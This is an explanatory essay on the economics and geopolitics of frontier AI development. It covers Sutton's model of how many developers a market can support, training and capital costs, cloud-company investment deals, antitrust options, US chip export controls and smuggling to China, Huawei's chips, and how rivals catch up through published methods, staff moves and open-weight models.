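Predictions of monopoly have not held up well so far. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a large lead and OpenAI had most of the market. A year later, 14 companies had models that outscored the original GPT-4. This is good evidence against a permanent monopoly at any fixed level of capability, but much weaker evidence about how many companies can afford to stay at the frontier, which keeps moving.

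### How many developers a market can support

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton gave a simple way to estimate how many firms a market can support. In his model, firms first decide whether to enter the market, and each entrant pays a cost F that it can't recover. They then choose how much to sell to customers who will spend a total of S.

With N equal firms, each has revenue of S/N. How much of this it keeps depends on how far it can hold the price above its running costs. A firm that sells one more unit earns the price of that unit, but it also lowers the price of everything it already sells. It stops expanding when the net gain equals the running cost c. If all N firms do this, the price settles at

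p = cN/(N − 1)

At that price, each firm keeps a fraction 1/N of its revenue after running costs. Its profit before paying for entry is therefore S/N × 1/N, or S/N². New firms keep arriving until this profit only just covers the cost of entry:

S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F)

For a market of $100 billion and an entry cost of $4 billion, both measured over the period for which a model stays on sale, the formula gives √25, or five firms. Each has $20 billion in revenue and keeps a fifth of it, $4 billion, which exactly pays for its model. A sixth firm would reduce the amount each keeps to about $2.8 billion, so all six would lose money.

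The number of firms a market can support grows with the square root of its size, so a market has to become four times as large to support twice as many firms. Each new entrant reduces profits by taking a share of the customers and pushing down the price.

Fiercer price competition leaves room for fewer firms. If two companies sell identical models and customers always choose the cheaper one, each will undercut the other until the price falls to the cost of running the model. Neither can then pay for training, and only one can survive. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this in 2024, when many observers said that leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. Low prices are good for customers, but they can be a sign that some developers will have to leave the market. There is room for more developers if their models are good at different things.

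### When competition raises the cost of entry

So far F has been a fixed number, like the price of a standard factory. Sutton was particularly interested in industries where companies choose how much to sink into advertising or research to make their products more attractive. AI is such an industry. Developers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and model performance, so a company can, to some extent, get a better model by spending more.

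Suppose the market in the example grows from $100 billion to $400 billion. Each of the five existing developers now makes $16 billion before paying for its model, four times the model's cost. If F stayed at $4 billion, newcomers would enter until there were ten firms. But one of the five could spend $8 billion on a better model and take customers from the other four, who would have to match it or lose much of their revenue. One of them might then spend $12 billion. If this continues until a competitive model costs $16 billion, the market again supports only five firms. A sixth would stay out because it would expect to earn only about $11 billion before paying $16 billion for its model.

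| Market size, S | Entry cost, F | Firms, √(S/F) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 10 |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 |
| $400 billion | $64 billion | 2.5, so 2 in practice |

The market has quadrupled, but no new developer has entered it. None of the five developers has done anything illegal or tried to exclude a rival, and all of them may be competing as hard as they can.

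How much training costs escalate depends on how much customers will pay for the best model. If most customers are content with a model that is good enough, extra spending wins few of them, so developers have little reason to keep spending more on training. The escalation should therefore be greatest at the top of the market, among buyers such as cyber agencies and research laboratories, and smallest in routine office work.

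Korinek and Vipra describe the same tension in today's market. Rising costs mean that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast", but the market is growing too, and they don't claim to know whether costs or the market will grow faster. Under the formula, if entry costs triple and the market doubles every year, the number of firms falls from five to about three after two years.

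Some companies have already stopped competing. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for all three deals was the realisation that fewer companies could survive.

### What frontier training costs now

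Epoch AI estimated that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and found that spending on compute for frontier systems had grown about 3.1-fold a year. Korinek and Vipra, who report both figures, say that simple extrapolation might lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. If costs grew at that rate from Gemini Ultra's, a frontier training run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and reach a trillion dollars in 2031. Korinek and Vipra don't expect such growth to last, because no sector can outgrow the economy indefinitely.

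The $3.8 billion figure is a projection rather than a known cost. It may well be too high, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. If F is $500 million instead of $4 billion, the number of firms in a $100 billion market rises from five to fourteen. Because F is so uncertain, the formula is better for explaining what makes the number of firms rise or fall than for predicting it.

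Entering the market also costs more than a single training run. Published estimates usually count only the compute for the final run, but developers also pay for trial runs, researchers, data and ideas that fail. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose a lot of money, but attribute this mostly to investment in research and growth rather than to models that failed to pay for themselves. That is a fair judgement of past models, but it is less reassuring for a newcomer, which also has to pay for research and can't stop without falling behind.

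Spending on data centres and equipment is far larger. According to the OECD, the five largest US technology firms had capital expenditure of $400 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026. Later plans were higher. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) lists planned spending for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These four companies alone could spend up to $740 billion.

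The $740 billion buys buildings and chips that last for several models, and much of the capacity serves customers rather than training. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also rent capacity to other businesses, including rival developers. Neither the total nor one company's share of it should therefore be used as F in Sutton's formula. The spending still affects who can enter, because a company that already owns data centres for its other businesses can use them for training, while a start-up has to raise the money to build its own or rent capacity from someone else.

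Capital is unevenly spread among countries as well. The OECD estimates that AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than twice that of other member countries. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) considers several futures that differ in who pays for training, because private investors may not always be able to.

### Cloud companies as suppliers, investors and rivals

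Most developers rent their computing from a cloud company, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of that market. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes how Microsoft went from supplying OpenAI to sharing in its profits. ChatGPT became very popular after its release in November 2022, but it was free to use and by some estimates cost $700,000 a day to run. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits. OpenAI made Microsoft its only cloud provider and gave it an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. Microsoft would also receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49% afterwards.

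Cloud credits are an unusual investment because the developer can spend them only with the cloud company that provides them. They pay for training, but they also bring the cloud company a large customer and make it harder for the developer to switch providers.

Staff at the FTC, a US competition agency, examined this partnership and two others, Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and published their findings in January 2025. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and all three cloud companies also developed their own models. According to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025), the staff found that the deals gave the investors "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" to varying degrees. The staff's main concern about information was that the investors could see sensitive technical and business details that other companies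 may not be able to get. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, warned that such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of important inputs.

Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak agreed with only part of the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

These investments helped OpenAI and Anthropic pay for training they might not otherwise have afforded, so there are probably more frontier developers than there would have been without them. But the developers are less independent than they appear. Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it and supplies it with computing. If customers switch from Google's Gemini models to Anthropic's, Google recovers some of the lost revenue.

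Goldstein and Salib object that no cloud company owns or controls these developers outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they collaborate. The ties have also loosened. According to a timeline by KubeDojo, an online course, an April 2026 amendment moved Microsoft from exclusive rights towards being a primary partner with a non-exclusive licence. Two months earlier, OpenAI had raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon and Nvidia. It now depends less on Microsoft, but its newer backers also supply computing.

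### Why several developers survive

Investors have so far been willing to fund many attempts to build frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in March 2023, had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. If investors expect an enormous market, they will support more companies than current revenue could.

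This support could disappear quickly. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) compares AI with the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. Capital expenditure by listed US telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed, although people kept using the networks they had built. Marciniak notes that profitable companies with large cash flows are paying for much of the AI boom, unlike the indebted newcomers of the 1990s. That protection has weakened. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. A crash would probably hurt independent developers most, since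 Google and Microsoft have income from other businesses.

Customers also help several developers stay in business by using more than one model. A software company can send difficult problems to one developer and routine ones to another, often through OpenRouter, and change the arrangement the following week. A developer that is second best overall can therefore still sell to people who prefer it for a particular task. Individuals switch less readily. Korinek and Vipra point out that a flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for a second service, and that habit keeps people with the company they tried first. The OECD expects that security concerns could also make switching more expensive for businesses as agents become part of their computer systems.

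Models also become obsolete quickly, so a leading developer has to keep producing better ones to stay ahead. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price has risen from two to eight in three years, and developers usually stay in this group for only a few months. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. The OECD nevertheless calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it.

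Rapid obsolescence helps newcomers by preventing a leader from relying on an old model, but it also makes every developer pay for new models more often, which reduces the number of firms that can survive. If each developer in a market worth $100 billion a year needs one $4 billion model annually, the market can support five firms. If each needs two, the annual cost per firm is $8 billion and it can support three.

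Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are no barrier to competition because a company can match the best model months later for a fraction of the price. This imitation increases the number of suppliers, but it also takes revenue from the leaders. If followers win half of a $100 billion market, the remaining $50 billion supports only three firms that each spend $4 billion.

### What antitrust law can and cannot change

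Antitrust law mainly deals with what companies do to their rivals and customers. Authorities can block a merger or investigate a deal that has much the same effect, such as Microsoft's with Inflection. They can also act against exclusive contracts and against cloud companies that give their own models better terms than competitors' models. Korinek and Vipra also suggest common technical standards that make switching easier, and rules requiring a dominant developer to treat similar customers alike. These measures can stop a company from making a temporary lead permanent.

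Courts can't make training cheap by breaking up developers. If a court split one of the five developers in the earlier example in two, each of the six resulting companies would earn about $2.8 billion towards a model costing $4 billion, and one would probably soon close or sell itself to another. US law also doesn't forbid a company from gaining a monopoly simply by making a better product.

Some scholars want to go beyond ordinary antitrust. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman believe that AI may be a natural monopoly and propose treating developers somewhat like public utilities, with regulated prices or publicly funded alternatives. Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now. They argue that developers invest because they hope to earn high profits for a while, and that price controls would remove this incentive. The disagreement is largely about whether those profits will be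 temporary. Regulation would do more harm than good if rivals catch up within months, but if a leader's advantage starts to accumulate, waiting could be harmful because it is hard to undo a merger or revive competitors that have closed. The OECD sees both dangers and recommends close monitoring.

Governments can also promote competition among the businesses that build products on foundation models, or subsidise computing. Neither policy adds another frontier developer, and neither always helps consumers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) modelled one developer supplying two such businesses. Fiercer price competition between the two gave them less reason to pay for improving the foundation model they used. Policies that encouraged price competition benefited consumers only when computing or data preparation was expensive, and computing subsidies did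 so only when these were cheap.

The most promising way for the law to lower the cost of entry is to make companies share what they know. Corrigan describes a 1956 settlement that required the telephone monopoly AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents without charge. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, much of it from small and medium-sized companies, and the settlement helped create the American semiconductor industry. A similar order could require AI developers to disclose how they design and train their models, which would spare newcomers some expensive research, though they would still have to pay for compute. Disclosure would also spread dangerous abilities. Korinek and Vipra conclude that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments will have to put safety ahead of competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*,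 finds that fear of prosecution under antitrust law may already deter developers from working together on safety.

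## How governments use chips to decide who can train

A developer with enough money to train a frontier model still needs chips and a supplier allowed to sell them. Very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a government with authority over one of those companies can hold back every developer in another country, however rich. Such controls concentrate AI capability in fewer countries, but they have little effect on which American company leads or whether one AI system outgrows the rest.

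### From minerals to data centres

An AI chip starts as refined silicon and small amounts of metals such as gallium. Machines from the Dutch company ASML use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers. Factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the logic chip and feeds it data. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and memory chips into one device.

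Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning one or a few suppliers control them and buyers have no substitute. Akimitsu's figures show how much concentration varies along the chain.

| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One company, about 57% | 4,174 |
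| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

The gallium figure is calculated by country, and the others by company. A fire at one factory could stop EUV production, but stopping the gallium supply would probably take a decision by the Chinese government. Electricity also limits who can build, though it has no comparable index. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

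A government doesn't automatically control a chokepoint in its own country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but production on Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam, it counts one position for companies and four for production. It concludes that neither a company's headquarters nor its production sites give the host government control by themselves. The United States makes no EUV machines and few of the most advanced chips, yet it restricts the sale of both, partly through the foreign direct product rule. This rule requires an American licence for certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

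### Why a cheap mineral can be a threat

Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so it may seem odd that anyone worries about it. Akimitsu explains the danger with an input's cost share, θ. If a product costs C to make and needs a quantity x of an input with price p, then

θ = px/C

A small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage multiplied by θ, the input's share of the cost. Suppose that gallium accounts for one ten-thousandth of the cost of a $40,000 chip, or $4. If its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost $36 more, an increase of 0.09%, which is too little to make anyone cancel a data centre. The threat is that a supplier cuts off gallium altogether, because a factory that needs it can't finish the chip without it.

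China used this leverage in 2023, when it made exporters of gallium and germanium apply for licences, and in 2024, when it banned sales of both metals to American buyers. Akimitsu reports that gallium then became much more expensive outside China. In November 2025, during a trade truce with Washington, Beijing suspended the ban for about a year, so the controls have also been useful in bargaining.

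China's position comes more from refining minerals than from having large reserves. It has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the cobalt, and has 32% of graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite. Gallium has no ore of its own, and producers recover it as a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived.

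Other countries could rebuild their gallium supply by adding recovery equipment to existing plants. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. If China cut off exports, the harm would be greatest in the first few years, before the new equipment was running. EUV lithography is much harder to replace, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

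### Who holds the compute

In early 2026, the United States was commonly estimated to have 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU less than 5% (e.g. in the Japanese bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly*, 2026). The American and Chinese shares match Epoch AI's count of large groups of AI chips in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they included only verified systems.

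Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, using customs records and domestic production to work out where chips ended up. It puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The earlier 15% estimate used a different method, so the lower figure doesn't show that China's share fell.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's database of chip owners to estimate China's share of compute at about 11%, measured by electrical power. But the database excludes smuggled chips. If they make up a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, including them would raise the share to about 16%. Europe 2031 expects Europe to have about 5% in 2031, despite plans for publicly funded computing centres.

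Chip ownership has also become more concentrated among companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most frontier developers use chips they don't own (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*).

Frontier developers probably use less than half of total AI chip capacity, so they can still expand by taking capacity from other users. Epoch AI expects their share to rise substantially within a few years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production, and more chips for one developer would more often mean fewer for another.

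### How a chip control is meant to widen a lead

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before shipping a product abroad. Since October 2022, the US government has used such controls to slow Chinese AI development. The reasoning is easiest to follow with an example of two equally skilled developers, a leader with 100,000 chips and a follower with 25,000 of the same kind.

If testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for a week, a leader with 100,000 chips can test 100 ideas a week and a follower with 25,000 can test 25, so the follower discovers improvements more slowly. A main training run that occupies all the leader's chips for three months would take the follower a year, by which time the model would be out of date. The follower could instead finish in three months with a quarter of the compute, but would get a weaker model. Once the models are on sale, the leader can run four times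 as many copies, serve more customers and use the income to buy more chips.

A rough calculation shows how long a lag this might cause. Suppose that both developers know the same methods and the follower always has 1/r of the leader's training compute. Training compute has doubled about every six months, which is fourfold growth a year, while better algorithms have made each chip go nearly three times as far. The two together multiply effective compute by about g = 11 each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

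L = ln r / ln g years

A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute (r = 4) lags by about seven months, and one with a seventh, roughly China's compute relative to America's, lags by about ten. Halving a follower's chips adds only three and a half months, because everything else is improving so quickly. The lag stays constant as long as the ratio does, so a control has to increase the ratio every year to keep pushing a rival further back.

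The calculation is crude because no country puts all its compute into one model and followers can copy some of the leader's work. It also measures only how far the follower's models lag behind. Even with an equally good model, a follower with a seventh as many chips can run only about a seventh as many copies.

### The American rules in late 2026

US policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controls on some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

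In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to export some advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists Nvidia's H200 among them. Sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States and guard against unauthorised remote use. The Federal Register text also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount that goes to American customers.

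Renting remained the largest gap. BIS guidance from May 2026 required licences to supply chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever they operated, but a Chinese developer could still train on rented chips in a foreign data centre, for example in Malaysia, without importing any. A new rule took effect on 19 November to stop Chinese companies from using what BIS (2026) calls "remote computing arrangements" to get round the existing controls.

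Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, has a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, while a frontier training run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

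Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer can't split a large training run among several small sites. The customer could still answer users' questions from unconnected sites, because each copy of a model can work alone. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays a similar prediction from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models abroad.

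The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

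The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include a reversal of the January policy on the H200. Washington is therefore making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad but is still willing to consider some chip sales to them.

The officials who make these decisions disagree. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over foreign chip sales and a clash between the treasury and commerce secretaries earlier in November. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

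### Smuggled and licensed chips

Smuggling has probably supplied a large part of China's compute, but the exact share is unknown. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI uses evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and of chips being resold inside China. The same chips may appear in both, so adding the two could count some chips twice.

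Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently. SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, that is about a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range.

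Licensed sales could add even more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that filling China's H200 orders would supply about four times the compute of the chips China could make in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Beijing has also restricted chip imports. TIME reports that Chinese customs officials at first blocked the H200. In November, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while the Chinese government let in only some. Several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips that Huawei, China's leading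 AI chip designer, will produce this year. Beijing may want to protect demand for Huawei's chips, even if that leaves Chinese developers with less compute for now.

### What Chinese chips can do

Huawei's AI chips are slower than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them. Its Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output in H100-equivalents would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's own chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone.

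Memory is the main bottleneck. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. That is a 99-fold advantage, so Huawei's computing output would be about 1% of Nvidia's if it used only Chinese HBM. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times that much HBM, the figure would rise to only about 11%. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic in its chips, but the first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

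Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, with 384 in one system compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This can work at a single site if the company has enough chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

Meituan reportedly trained LongCat 2.0 only on Chinese chips, which makes it the best evidence that Chinese hardware is good enough to train a competitive model. Its popularity on OpenRouter disproves the strongest claim for export controls, that Chinese developers can't train a useful large model without Nvidia chips. But popularity is weak evidence of how well the model handles the hardest tasks, and one successful model doesn't show that China can make enough chips for all its developers.

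Chips described as Chinese can also contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, that found logic from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the old stockpile to run out in 2026.

Claims about training need similar care. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of its V4 model's training. Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that Huawei didn't specify whether this included the costly pre-training or only the lighter work afterwards.

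### Have the controls worked?

Export controls have almost certainly reduced China's compute. Huawei can't buy the best lithography machines or enough memory, and smugglers have to take risks to obtain chips that American companies can order. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI.

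Evidence about models is less favourable to the controls. In the simple calculation, the sevenfold difference in compute would put Chinese models about ten months behind, but most estimates from the autumn of 2026 were three to seven months. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity has encouraged Chinese developers to build models that need less compute, and that Chinese chips are beginning to be used for training. These efficiency gains help Chinese developers catch up less than they otherwise would, because they publish many of their methods and American companies can apply them to far more chips.

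Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without export controls, and access to chips isn't the only difference between China and the United States. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese firms would probably buy fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls, though a shortage of chips also limits how much they can sell.

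*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility that Chinese models will fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Nine months is a plausible upper limit. It is close to the lag one would predict from the compute ratio alone, so the lag could grow that long if Chinese developers lost most of their ability to copy. It is also only slightly longer than the eight months CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

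The November rule can't explain any lag measured so far, because existing customers keep their access until February and a new model takes months to train. If the rule works, its effect should begin to appear in Chinese models released from about mid-2027. If the lag is still between three and seven months at the end of that year, with the rule enforced and few H200s delivered, that would be good evidence that chip controls hold back a rival's models much less than their supporters expect.

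## How rivals catch up: open models, distillation, talent and theft

Chinese models are not as far behind as one would expect from China's shortage of compute alone, partly because followers don't have to discover everything themselves. They can read a leader's papers, hire its staff, download open weights, train on other models' outputs or steal secrets. Training also gets cheaper every year. All of this spreads capability among companies, and some of it among countries too.

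### Cheaper training helps leaders as well as followers

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could label the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms. They write a model's performance p as

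p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training, f_h converts that money into computing operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two results. A given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first (the performance effect).

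Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each model, a follower $100 million and a university $1 million. Each year, a dollar buys four times as much effective compute as the year before, which is roughly the recent rate of improvement for chips and algorithms together. One unit is the effective compute that $1 million buys at the start. Suppose also that a model needs 1,000 units to write reliable software and 10,000 to run a research project.

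| Year | University | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 1,024,000 |

The leader can train a software-writing model immediately. The follower can train one after 20 months, but by then the leader has 10,000 units of effective compute and can train the first research model. The university has to wait five years to train the software-writing model. The follower stays 20 months behind the leader because it always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

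In practice, leaders also increase their budgets. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and OpenAI spent more on GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large developers double their training investment every two years. If the leader in the example did that and the follower didn't, the lag would grow from 20 months to 28 after five years. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives a reason to expect budgets to grow. If companies can substitute AI for other things they buy, cheaper training leads them to spend a larger share of their money on AI.

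The leader's advantage matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs could already recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little. The advantage matters more in contests such as financial trading, where being slightly better than an opponent can decide who wins.

The lag also gives defenders time. A leader whose model can find software flaws could help fix them before followers have models that can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

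### Published methods and researchers who change jobs

The example assumes everyone has equally good algorithms. If the leader has secret methods that make its chips three times as productive, the follower has only a thirtieth of the leader's effective compute, and its lag rises from 20 months to 29. Publishing the methods would bring the lag back to 20 months. A paper doesn't supply the chips or data, though, and often leaves out the practical knowledge needed to make a method work on thousands of chips at once.

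Leading American developers publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. A researcher who moves leaves behind the weights, data and chips, but knows which experiments worked and, just as usefully, which failed.

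Most of this movement probably helps companies catch up within a country, but China also has many researchers of its own. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). These figures show that China has skilled researchers, but not that they know as much as their American counterparts about the leaders' unpublished methods.

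Some methods also help large developers more than small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. In experiments with small language models, far below frontier scale, advances of the first kind together improved performance as much as using up to 3.5 times the compute, while the second kind made the smallest models worse. Chinese developers are probably large enough to use most published methods, but a university may not be.

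### Why some developers give their weights away

Open weights spread the use of AI much more widely than the ability to develop it. Anyone can adapt and keep an open-weight model, but the weights don't necessarily come with the training data or code, as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) points out. Recipients may therefore be unable to repeat the training or make the next model. They also need chips to run the model. According to Clark's *Import AI 465*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than any single chip holds.

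Chinese developers have commercial reasons to release weights. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin said in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that doing so enlists developers around the world to test and improve the models. It also lets customers run the models on their own chips, which helps a developer that is short of chips. A follower gives up less revenue than a leader would, because few customers pay a premium for the second-best model, and releasing the weights puts pressure on the leader's prices. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it on Arena's text comparisons.

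The leading American AI companies earn their money from subscriptions, licences and per-token charges, which would be harder to collect if anyone could run their models. They also worry about misuse. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

In August 2026 Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open models. The White House considers them strategically valuable because they could become global standards. But on the day Cairncross spoke, it told developers that its voluntary testing programme, which lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, would not cover open-weight models. Nobody can recall these models once they are released. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that most AI policy relies on a few companies controlling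 access to powerful models, and that releases such as Kimi K3 remove that control.

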